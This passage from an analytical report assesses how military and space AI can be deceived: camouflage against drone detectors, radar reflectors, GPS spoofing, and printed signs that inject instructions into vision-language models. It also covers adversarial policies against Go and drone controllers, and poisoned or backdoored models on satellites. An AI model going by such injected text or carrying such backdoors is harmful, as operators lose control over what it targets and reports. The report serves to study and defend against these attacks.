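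According to the article, even a decoy that the software rejects might use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. The first effect is plausible, but the argument for the second is weaker for a drone's own detector, which processes every frame with or without a decoy. Decoys add work mainly in later steps, where people or software have to check each report. The article also cites Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026 using false signatures and feints. The corps also jammed Russian drones and attacked their pilots, so the operation's success isn't evidence of how much the deception contributed or whether it fooled any software.

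### How long does each round last?

When an army changes its vehicles' camouflage, the enemy's detector misses some of them until the developer collects and labels new pictures and retrains the model. The army then changes the camouflage again. Suppose Russia changes its paint every six weeks and Ukraine needs two weeks to retrain. If every new pattern fools the old model completely, the paint works a third of the time, or all the time if retraining takes six months.

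Nobody has published real values for either number. For the Russian side, the 2026 case suggests roughly seven weeks, the time between the Hornet footage of 13 April and the photographs of late May. But soldiers may have reacted to earlier strikes or painted trucks before anyone photographed them. For the Ukrainian side, the only evidence is a Brave1 spokesman's claim that the Ukrainians are adapting faster than the Russians, in an Economist article that Infobae republished in July.

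American officials were worried about much slower updates in 2024. Moore described models that developers might update only twice a year. They could spend six months training a model to recognise aircraft covered with tyres, and the enemy could put something else on the aircraft the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models in Ukraine had to change every week because Russian tactics did. These figures were illustrations and estimates rather than measurements from actual cases. Moore wanted users in the field to label new images and retrain models themselves, and was about to test whether they could do it without an engineer.

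Noticing the problem may take longer than retraining. If a model misses a truck, there is no record of the error unless somebody reviews the video, so the developer may not know about it. Bright stripes are an exception because people post photographs of them online. Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of images of painted trucks, but a developer could generate many of them on a computer. Varying the paint at random in those images would also teach the model to rely less on colour. Newdick considers it unclear whether this could cope with an endless supply of new patterns.

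A developer could instead train drones to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the camouflage would mark its owner as hostile. But Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Russia could also go back to plain green, which would take little more than repainting.

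## Can radar, navigation and learned tactics be misled too?

Radar doesn't register colour, so stripes that alter a camera's image don't alter a radar's in the same way. An opponent can still add false echoes to a radar image, feed a drone's satellite receiver a false position, show written instructions to a model that processes text, or manoeuvre in ways that were absent from a learned controller's training. False echoes and false positions mostly exploit the physics of the signals, so they also work on systems without AI. Misleading text and unfamiliar manoeuvres exploit what a model has learned. These last two attacks have high success rates in laboratories and simulators, but nobody appears to have documented either in combat.

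### Radar

The size of a radar's antenna limits the detail it can resolve. The beam from an antenna of length D spreads as it travels, and at range R it covers a strip about

λ × R / D

wide, where λ is the wavelength. For a 2-metre antenna, a wavelength of 2 centimetres and a range of 20 kilometres, the strip is 200 metres wide, so two trucks side by side blur together. Synthetic aperture radar avoids this by moving. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses all along its path, and a computer combines the echoes as though one antenna as long as the path had received them. The finest detail is then about

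λ × R / (2L),

where L is the length of the path. Over 200 metres of flight, that comes to 1 metre.

Radar imaging works at night and through cloud, but only trained analysts can read the images well, so interpreting them is an obvious job for a model. Vehicles look bright because their smooth metal surfaces and right angles return much of the radar pulse. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, strengthens this effect by sending the pulse straight back to its source.

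Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in a simulation. They trained a detector on ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision of 57%. Adding the calculated echo of a foot-wide reflector to the middle of each vehicle cut the score to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%.

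Retraining worked so well partly because the developer knew to expect a bright spot of known size in the middle of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues thought that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely, though they didn't test this. A reflector's echo grows with the fourth power of its width, so doubling the width makes the echo 16 times stronger, and retraining cannot recover a vehicle hidden by the glare. But ordinary software can easily find the glare, and an analyst who notices it can send an aircraft with a camera. The team therefore considered reflectors a poor tactic.

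In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) used simulation to search for an arrangement of four reflectors on and around a vehicle that would make a recognition model misidentify the vehicle's type from any radar direction. Their arrangements succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 7.4% for random arrangements that covered the same directions. With eight reflectors, the rate rose to 82.2%. An attacker who knew the radar's exact direction needed only one reflector to succeed up to 99.2% of the time.

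The difference between 69.1% and 7.4% must come mostly from the model, since both arrangements sent echoes in the same directions. That counts against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that AI target recognition adds no practical weakness to radar. But the reflectors only changed which type of vehicle the model identified, and all ten types in the image collection were military, so a tank mistaken for another armoured vehicle is still a target.

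Lemeire and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind. Their simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. A real crew would have to mount each reflector precisely, perhaps in front of a sight or a moving part, and realign it whenever the vehicle moved.

A transmitter gives the attacker more freedom. Radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return, so an echo that arrives a microsecond late appears 150 metres farther away. A device that records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies can place false objects in the image or hide real ones in noise. The device has to track the radar very accurately, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. The false object is in the image before anyone analyses it, so it can deceive both people and software. Zhang and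 colleagues point out that an army with such a transmitter has no reason to settle for subtle noise that fools only the software.

An attacker can create false distance readings by firing laser pulses at a lidar sensor. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that doing this blindly didn't fool the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software. When they chose the false points to suit the model, the detector reported a nonexistent vehicle about 75% of the time. They measured this by adding points to recorded data, which is much easier than keeping a laser aimed at a moving vehicle.

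### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio signals cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny change in timing can shift the calculated position a long way. A spoofer transmits imitation signals slightly stronger than the real ones and, once the receiver is following the imitations, gradually changes their timing.

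The drone then moves in the opposite direction to the error. If e is the error, then

believed position = true position + e.

The autopilot keeps the position reported by the receiver on the planned route, so an error in that position moves the drone off the route by the same distance in the opposite direction. If the receiver places a drone 300 metres too far east, the drone will fly 300 metres west of its route while its instruments show it on course.

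Ships can be misled in the same way. In 2013 the engineer Todd Humphreys, with permission, sent false GPS signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The yacht's screens showed a drift that wasn't happening, and the crew steered off course when they corrected for it.

Inertial sensors provide a check because they measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. The navigation computer adds up these measurements to estimate how far the drone has moved, but it adds up their errors as well. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of

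½ × b × t²

after time t. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump in position, but they are much worse at exposing a slow one. A spoofer who shifted the position by 10 centimetres a second might go unnoticed, though it would take ten minutes to move the drone 60 metres.

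A camera can provide a position check that doesn't get worse with time. Software works out where the drone is by comparing the ground below with stored images. This is unreliable over water, fresh snow or thick cloud, but radio signals don't affect it.

In late 2024 dozens of Shahed drones strayed into Belarus. Observers mostly attributed this to Ukrainian spoofing, although jammed or faulty receivers could have diverted some of them. Russia has responded to spoofing with autonomous guidance, which it has used over Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya drones had no antennas, so they could not have received a false satellite signal.

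*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) describes jamming and spoofing as ineffective against autonomous drones. That is true of a drone with no receiver, but not of one that follows satellite signals most of the way and uses its camera only near the target. Spoofing could still send such a drone to the wrong place, where its detector would start searching for a target.

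Ground vehicles have room for more sensors that can check one another. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which covers a programme to attack military AI in field trials, discusses a ground vehicle likely to have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. DARPA told bidders that its red team would have to consider effects on several sensors.

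### Written instructions in the scene

A vehicle detector can't obey a sign, because all it produces is boxes and labels. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, which other software can turn into movement. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe its output as

y = F(V(I), T(p)),

where V converts the image I, and T the operator's instructions p, into a shared internal form that the language model F then combines. Words on a sign enter as part of I, but they can influence the answer much as the instructions in p do.

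Burbano and colleagues designed signs for three tasks: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, using a drone to find a particular car, and driving. They optimised the wording and colours on one set of images and tested the signs on another. They also printed signs and showed them to a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. The table shows how often two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5, gave the answer the attacker wanted.

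| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs worked better on GPT-4o, which the team attributed to its better ability to read text. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer without a sign, so its figures overstate the signs' effect. In the driving task, the signs added only 18 points, and the results varied widely. GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the danger of a collision in its explanation but still told the robot car to drive on.

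In a separate flight-simulator test, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof until the team put a sign on the debris-covered one, which the drone then chose in 92% of runs. The attack worked despite changes in height, angle and light during the approach.

The attacker in these tests knew the model's task and standing instructions and could try out signs on the model beforehand. An enemy might have none of these advantages. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knew little more than the system's name and could not query it. They selected the text offline and placed it where a model was likely to pay attention. The attack's success rate ranged from 70% to 98% across ten models in simulated environments. On a real unmanned ground vehicle,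 it stayed above 80% despite changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur. Keeping a mission's instructions secret may therefore offer little protection.

These rates come from signs that researchers selected because they worked. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a broader measurement in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models. Telling a model to ignore all text would create a different danger. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model turned because of a roadside advertisement but also drove past a road-closure sign.

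Text is unlikely to affect most current strike drones. DARPA told bidders in March 2025 to assume that the drones in its trials would carry small recognition models and no generative ones. The weakness could enter through a vision-language model, as in the drone tracking system that Burbano and colleagues attacked. In that system, an ordinary detector finds all the cars, and the vision-language model then decides which one matches the operator's description. An army that added such a model to make its drones more flexible would also give its enemy a way to influence them with text.

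### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, chooses actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The result depends on the opponents it meets in training. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to defeat one particular controller, often through behaviour that would fail against anyone else.

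The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program learned by repeatedly playing against a copy of KataGo that was no longer being trained. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights.

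An early attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without lookahead, by tricking it into passing too soon. The team blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the new attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

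The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts could learn its method and use it themselves, and the method also worked on other superhuman programs. Although KataGo plays very well on average, it had a weakness that a beginner could be taught to avoid.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. More search generally makes the program harder to beat.

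| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. A program trained on examples of the ring attack never lost to the original attacker, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But retraining stopped the attacks included in it and did much less against new ones, even variations on the ring. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so a developer can fix a known weakness with fairly little computing but has to find it before the enemy does.

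### Would this work on drones?

An experiment with interceptor drones suggests that unusual behaviour can defeat a learned controller even when nobody designed the behaviour for that purpose. Gavin and colleagues trained a net-carrying interceptor and an evading target against each other. In the larger of two simulated arenas, the interceptor caught the evading target in 66.5% of runs. It caught a hovering target in only 20.7%, and most of the failures occurred because it reached the ten-second time limit. A simple program that flew straight at the target caught the hovering drone every time, but caught the evading one in only 24.6% of runs.

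The target had always fled in training, so the interceptor had probably never learned to deal with one that stayed put. It also had no memory. Its input included the target's current position and speed but not how long the target had been still, so it had to act as if the target might flee at any moment. In the smaller arena, where targets probably nearly stopped more often in training, it caught the hovering drone 90.7% of the time. Hovering is a risky defence in a real war, since an enemy could give its interceptors the simple program as a backup.

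A drone's trained habits can also help its opponents. Designers of pursuit experiments usually penalise the target for flying near the walls. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of interceptors learned to exploit the target's resulting reluctance to approach the walls. A military drone trained to avoid a border or no-fly zone could give its pursuers the same advantage.

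More varied opponents in training should help. *AgilePE* (2026) notes that drones trained against scripted opponents cope badly with new tactics, and describes methods that keep a pool of earlier opponents so that the controller doesn't forget how to beat them. Practice against copies of itself is not enough to protect a program, since KataGo learned that way and was still beaten. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent that shares its habits may discourage a program from exploring unusual situations.

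Go is in some ways an easy game to defend, because it has a limited set of legal moves and both players see the whole board. But the attackers could also play as many games as they needed against an exact copy of their opponent. To do the same, an army would need the controller from a captured drone and a realistic simulator. The training might take little computing, since Gavin and colleagues trained both their drones in about an hour and a half on a single computer. However, their simulator gave each drone perfect information about the other, and a tactic that depends on precise reactions could fail with real cameras, wind and delays. Many drones now in use also offer less to exploit, because they only steer towards an object that a person or detector has already picked.

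Swarms have an extra weakness because each member reacts to the others. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, took control of one of ten small ground robots that had learned to gather in one place. The researchers trained it in simulation, without access to the other robots' models. In a real arena, it lured one robot away while the rest gathered as usual. In simulated combat in the video game StarCraft II, a single hostile member did more harm. Its teammates arrived at different times and spread their fire over several enemies, so they failed to destroy enemy units and came under heavier fire.

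Losing one robot out of nine is a modest result, and the attacker first has to hijack a member of the swarm or smuggle one in. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that may not need this, in which agents that belong to neither side mislead learned controllers, again in StarCraft II. Simple retraining gave poor protection. A more elaborate defence assumed that the defender knew how many hostile agents to expect, and it failed when the attackers changed that number and trained again.

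## Why are autonomous satellites exposed in different ways?

A satellite's recognition software can fail in the same ways as a drone's. But the satellite follows a predictable path, sends only part of what it sees to the ground, and carries a model that no engineer can take out and examine. An opponent can therefore time a deception more precisely, and the operators are less likely to notice it. The published evidence comes from laboratories, simulations and authorised exercises. Researchers have made a cloud detector report cloud over clear land, added false fires to NASA's fire-mapping output, and slipped 27 of 120 forged orbit records past a checking system.

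### What satellites do on their own

The European Space Agency (ESA) tested onboard image analysis with Φ-Sat-1, a small satellite launched in 2020. Its neural network picked out cloudy images so that the satellite could send down only the clear ones. In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (February 2026), Shigol, Peled and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that developers have tried most other uses of learned models in space only in simulations or on test equipment. The models that look for faults in a satellite's health data advise human operators and do not act themselves.

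The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has briefly let a neural network control a satellite's attitude, meaning the direction it faces, but not its path. AFRL (2026) announced on 28 July that it had sent the network, which it had trained by reinforcement learning, to a CubeSat, a very small satellite, already in orbit. Within a single orbit and without human help, the network turned the satellite to point where the mission required and avoided hazardous orientations.

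This demonstration flight also carried two safety systems, a watchdog that detects unfamiliar situations and guardrails that step in near safety limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", which let the laboratory see how they would have responded without giving them control. The flight is therefore good evidence that a learned controller can work in orbit, but weak evidence that the safety systems would stop a bad command. *LeLaR* (2025) had already reported a successful trial of an AI attitude controller in orbit. Mediasat, a Ukrainian trade site, expects much more testing before neural control becomes standard in working constellations.

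A more cautious design limits what the model controls. Whitney and Melville (2025) developed a CubeSat agent that chooses only high-level actions, such as turning towards the Sun, while conventional control software carries them out.

Some satellites manoeuvre by themselves every day. Starlink satellites frequently fire their thrusters to hold position and avoid collisions, as Chen (2026) notes in *TLE Data Deception Attacks Against Satellite Ground Stations*, a master's thesis from Taiwan. A satellite can be autonomous without machine learning, because software can avoid a collision by following written rules. Approaching another spacecraft by camera is harder, and researchers and space agencies are increasingly interested in using neural networks for it.

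### What is different in orbit

An opponent can calculate when a satellite will pass. A camera that can look up to an angle θ to either side of straight down, from a height h, has a given place in reach for about

2 × h × tan θ / v

seconds, where v is the speed at which the satellite's track moves over the ground. At a height of 550 kilometres, with θ = 30° and v = 7 kilometres a second, that is about 90 seconds. A unit that wants to display a decoy, or keep a real launcher under cover, has to do so only for those 90 seconds on each pass. Many imaging satellites travel in sun-synchronous orbits, which bring them over a place at about the same local time each day, so the schedule is easy to plan around. A large constellation leaves fewer gaps.

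The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, includes this kind of timing in SPARTA, its public catalogue of ways to attack spacecraft, where attackers use published orbits to choose when to transmit false signals to a satellite. According to the *SPARTA User Guide*, the catalogue covers both theoretically possible methods and those demonstrated in laboratories, workshops and exercises in orbit. A SPARTA entry is therefore not evidence that anybody has used the method in a conflict.

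Developers also have hardly any real pictures of foreign spacecraft to train on, because few cameras get close to one, so they make synthetic images from computer models. An opponent may be able to obtain the same model and compare it with its own spacecraft, or at least the drawings, to find differences.

Limited communication makes errors harder to notice. A satellite can talk to a ground station only while it is in view, and its cameras collect more data than the link can carry. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) that an attacker may exploit these limits by corrupting data in ways that ground staff can't check until later. The pilot of a strike drone sees the same video as the detector, but an analyst waiting for a satellite picture may see only what the onboard model selected to send.

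Thummala and colleagues also expect attackers to prefer weaknesses that operators can't fix quickly, because updating or retraining a model in orbit takes so much effort. AFRL's flight shows that operators can at least send up a new network, and the transfer may be manageable. For example, a 5-megabyte model (40 million bits) sent at 10,000 bits a second would need 67 minutes of contact, spread over nine eight-minute passes. At a million bits a second, it would take 40 seconds. Testing the new model thoroughly on the ground, with a faithful copy of the satellite's computer and camera, could easily take longer than either upload.

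The same update channel gives an attacker a way in. Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, revised March 2026), a SPARTA entry on data poisoning, describes how a team could train a model on poisoned data, package it and send it up as a routine update. The most likely attacker may be an insider. Training data in this field usually comes from earlier in the same mission or from a previous one. Weber and Franke argued in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* (2024) that recruiting an employee would probably be an easier way to alter that data than breaking in.

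Finally, satellites have little power and computing capacity to spare. Thummala and colleagues warn that the simpler models that fit on board may be less resistant to attacks, and that an attacker could drain the batteries by making the computer do needless work. Some of their examples assume that the attacker can already send the satellite commands, and they acknowledge that such an attacker has little reason to use subtle attacks on a model.

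### Models that look at Earth

About two-thirds of the planet is under cloud at any moment, so a satellite that discards cloudy images saves a great deal of communication time. But an opponent who can fool the cloud detector can get a clear image discarded. Some of the researchers who had put patches on car roofs tried this in a second 2021 study, Du, Law and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*. They rebuilt the network designed for the satellite Φ-Sat-1. The network takes three of the 13 wavelength bands that Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites record, two in or near the blue part of the spectrum and one in the near infrared, and labels the whole image "cloudy" or "not cloudy". The rebuilt detector labelled 95% of test images correctly.

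The team measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light in all 13 bands. They then looked for a pattern of paint mixtures with the lowest value of

−ln(confidence in "cloudy") + α × (mismatch with real paints) + β × (visible difference from the surroundings),

where α and β set how much each aim counts. The last term is meant to keep the pattern inconspicuous to a person looking at an ordinary colour picture, while the first makes it resemble cloud in the bands that the detector uses. The two aims partly conflict, because both involve blue light.

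In one of the team's examples, a pattern inserted into a cloudless scene made the detector label it cloudy with high confidence. Under Φ-Sat-1's rules, the satellite would not have sent the image to the ground. While a patch on a truck can at most hide the truck, this pattern would withhold a picture about 10 kilometres wide, including everything in it that a human analyst would have recognised without software.

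Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. This is fairly realistic here, because Φ-Sat-1's developers had published details of both the model and its training data. Painting the pattern is the bigger obstacle, because each pixel covers 20 metres of ground. Even a pattern of 10 by 10 pixels would be 200 metres wide and cover four hectares. The team did not test one outdoors. A sharper camera would allow a smaller pattern, but the attacker would still have to influence the label of the whole image. An army that only wants to avoid one satellite on one day could instead wait for real clouds.

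A more complete demonstration comes from fire detection, although it shows less about AI than people often assume. NASA's fire-mapping service takes infrared readings from two satellites, Terra and Aqua, and sends fire locations to users in more than 160 countries. The satellites broadcast without encryption so that scientists anywhere can receive the data, and nothing in the signal proves where it came from. In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if someone near a receiving station drowned out the satellite's signal with a stronger, false one.

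Researchers set up the processing software that NASA uses and fed it altered data. To create false fires, they took archived readings of California from 2015 and changed the infrared values at chosen places. The false fires had to pass several checks, such as being hotter than the land around them and not being in water. To hide real fires, the team flattened the infrared peaks, and the finished map showed no fires. Hiding fires was easier because the false data didn't have to match the terrain, so an attacker could more easily do it while the satellite was passing.

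Salkield and colleagues gave the altered data to the software as files and did not transmit anything to a real dish, though they estimated that the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000. The satellite's sensor would have recorded the scene correctly, and the fire software applied a series of fixed checks, so Weber and Franke are not quite right to cite the experiment as an early attack on AI in space that works by deceiving a sensor. A learned fire detector would probably have fared no better, because the false data would have reached the ground station before any analysis began. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting an unprotected radio link, and an authenticated link would defeat the attack regardless of which software analysed the data.

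Armed forces can protect their own satellites' links, but they also use public and commercial data. A US weather satellite launched as recently as 2022 had no authentication on its downlink.

An attacker who gets inside the satellite can also alter images before they are transmitted. In a 2023 exercise on ESA's experimental OPS-SAT satellite, a team from the defence company Thales altered pictures from the onboard camera and masked chosen areas while hiding its activity, according to Kratos' *Analysis of Thales' Successful Compromise of ESA OPS-SAT Experiment*. The team used ordinary hacking, and the exercise shows how much damage an intruder can do to satellite imagery without understanding any model.

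### Models that look at other spacecraft

A satellite that inspects, docks with or captures another must determine the other's pose, meaning its position and attitude relative to the camera. A neural network can estimate this from a single picture. The network in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) outputs three numbers for position and six for attitude.

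Its training data illustrates the problem with synthetic images. The team downloaded a 3D model of Jason-1, an ocean-monitoring satellite, from a public NASA website and used free software to render images of it along many approach paths, from 60 metres away to 10 metres. In the paper's sample list of paths, the target turns by no more than 10°. If the rest of the collection is similar, a target tumbling end over end would fall outside the training data. An opponent could learn this from the paper, download the same 3D model, render the missing views and test them on a copy of the network to find where it fails.

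The team attacked its own network with the fast gradient sign method, which RAND used on photographs, and reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could make the network estimate poses wrongly. The team then trained a second network to detect these attacks from SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. The detector was right 99.21% of the time in simulation and 96.29% on pictures from a laboratory mock-up.

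Even at an error rate of 3.71%, the detector would misjudge about 93 of the 2,500 images in each simulated approach. If it raised a false alarm on even a few of them, it could abort a good docking. The camera moves 50 metres during the approach, or 2 centimetres per image, so guidance software can partly compensate by rejecting any estimate that suddenly jumps by a metre. A slow drift is more dangerous, as it is with false satellite navigation. Sudden errors can still cause trouble by triggering a fault response, according to the SPARTA definition of false sensor data that MITRE's *Sensor Data* reproduces.

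The attack also changed the digital picture, which would require access to the approaching satellite's computer. An opponent can more easily change the surface of its own satellite, but it has to choose the pattern before launch, perhaps years before it knows which model the approaching satellite will use. The other side can photograph the pattern from a distance and retrain its model. On the ground in Ukraine, by contrast, a crew can repaint a truck overnight. A satellite in orbit can still turn, tumble or unfold something new, which is probably more useful than a computed pattern.

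An attacker who poisons the training data would not need to know the model in advance. *6DAttack* (2025) describes a backdoor for pose estimation in which the trigger is a three-dimensional object. The attacker adds the object to a few training images, changes their pose labels and publishes the dataset. When the object appears, a model trained on those images should report a pose that is wrong by an amount the attacker chose. The work concerns pose estimation in general and included no spacecraft. But the attack deserves attention because spacecraft pose estimation has so few real images that it depends heavily on shared synthetic datasets.

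### Models that judge behaviour from a catalogue

Most people who follow satellites rely on downloaded orbital elements rather than their own observations. These elements are a short set of numbers that describe the size, shape and tilt of an orbit and the satellite's place on it at a given time. The common format, the two-line element set (TLE), has no built-in way to prove who wrote a record. Software uses the elements to predict where to point an antenna, and a model can compare them with past records to flag a satellite that is behaving unusually.

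A small false entry soon becomes a large error. For a circular orbit of radius a, the satellite's angular speed n obeys Kepler's third law,

n² × a³ = μ,

where μ is a constant for the Earth. If a record gives the radius wrongly by a small amount Δa, the predicted position slips along the orbit by about 3π × Δa on every revolution. An error of 1 kilometre therefore grows by 9.4 kilometres per orbit. A Starlink satellite makes about 15 orbits a day, so after a day the prediction is some 140 kilometres out. For a satellite passing overhead at 550 kilometres, that is an error of about 14°, enough for a narrow antenna beam to miss it.

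Chen studied an opponent who can alter the records before a ground station reads them, in transit or in the station's database. When a satellite has moved to an unusual orbit, the opponent replaces the record that would reveal this with one that looks typical of the satellite's constellation. The opponent also adjusts the remaining numbers so that the satellite's position still seems to follow from earlier records.

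Chen built a three-stage checker to catch such forgeries. It first learns the normal spread of orbits in the Starlink constellation and picks out records that fit badly. It then looks among those for records that are easy to separate from the rest, and finally groups them to distinguish patterns from isolated noise. In a simulated attack on 6,186 records, Chen inserted 120 forgeries. The checker caught 93 and missed 27, so the attacker succeeded 22.5% of the time. With only 120 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 16% and 31%.

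How useful this would be depends on how many false alarms it raises, and Chen's summary of the attack results does not include that figure. The first stage treats the least typical tenth of every batch as suspicious. In a batch of 6,186, that would be about 619 records, at least 499 of them genuine, which the later stages would have to clear. This tenth, which Chen calls a "baseline forgery rate", results from where the threshold was set and is not evidence of forgery. On ordinary Starlink data from December 2025, the system flagged an average of 2.9% of records when it compared them with the previous five days and 4.4% when it used ten. Satellites that manoeuvre often will keep producing such alarms.

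A forged record also deceives only the people who rely on it. One of Chen's examples hides a change of more than 100 kilometres in the size of an orbit. By the formula above, the real satellite would be more than 900 kilometres from its predicted position after one revolution, and the next radar or telescope pointed at that position would find nothing there. A military tracking network with its own sensors should notice that quickly, but a small company or an allied headquarters that only downloads the catalogue might not. Small manoeuvres would be easier to hide from all of them.

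An opponent may be able to mislead a model without forging any of its training data. If the opponent's satellites make frequent, harmless approaches to others for a few years, a model trained on genuine records will learn that approaches are normal. This is like painting red stars on tanks in peacetime, though the approaches use up fuel.

### The Ben-Gurion risk assessment

Shigol and colleagues tried to rank these dangers systematically by scoring the attacks that five published uses of machine learning in satellite systems face. They used a method called FRAME, which combines a questionnaire about the system, filled in with help from a language model, with expert judgements of how feasible each attack is and success rates from earlier research. The table gives their average scores for attacks on integrity, which make a model produce wrong answers.

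| Use of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shaping radio beams from a high orbit | 9.03 |
| Sharing out beams and frequencies | 8.93 |
| Detecting interference in received signals | 8.34 |
| Monitoring a satellite's health | 7.23 |
| Avoiding jamming | 6.97 |

Poisoning and evasion were among the leading threats in all five uses. The most common attack, which appeared in four of the five with an average score of 8.42, was a black-box form of poisoning in which the opponent uses the model's decisions to plan the attack. For example, if a model that avoids jamming keeps learning from experience, a jammer can block one channel, watch which one the satellite moves to, and repeat this until the model learns to choose channels poorly.

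The 8.42 depends on weights that Shigol and colleagues assigned by judgement when they adapted FRAME to space. It is not a probability, and it doesn't come from attacks on satellites. A model on a user's terminal gets a weight of 1.0 for how easily an attacker can reach it, one at a ground station 0.7, one in a satellite's payload 0.4 and one in its central systems 0.1. Private and research operators get a weight of 0.8 and governments 0.2. Shigol and colleagues call these values heuristic, meant for comparing risks rather than measuring them, and want future researchers to calibrate them by surveying experts.

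They checked whether the weights affected the result by changing the gap between those for low and high orbits, for example by lowering the weight for high orbits from 0.7 to 0.4. The scores changed, but poisoning and other integrity attacks still ranked highest. This is only partly reassuring, because if a weight raises or lowers the score of every attack on a given satellite by the same proportion, changing it can't alter their order. A harder test would vary the judgements about the attacks themselves.

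The paper's abstract singles out anti-jamming and health monitoring as especially vulnerable, yet these have the two lowest scores in the table. None of the five uses involves images, so the assessment offers no direct guidance on cloud detectors or pose estimation.

Its concern about poisoning does have some independent support. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition to find hidden triggers in models that forecast satellite health data. The organisers chose the topic because engineers at ESA's operations centre had helped to identify poisoning of such models as one of the main real threats. They used a well-known method for finding triggers as a starting point, but it had trouble recovering the trigger's exact form.

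### Defences that suit orbit

Shigol and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, most of which are meant to restore what operators lose when a model leaves the ground. The simplest is to authenticate every update. The developer signs the model file with a secret key, and the satellite rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops an outsider from substituting a model in transit, but it doesn't protect against a model that the developer trained on poisoned data, since the developer will sign that one too. The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA account of compromised updates describes an attacker inside the ground system who queues a false update through the normal procedures. The signing key therefore has to be kept out of reach of the computers that send the commands.

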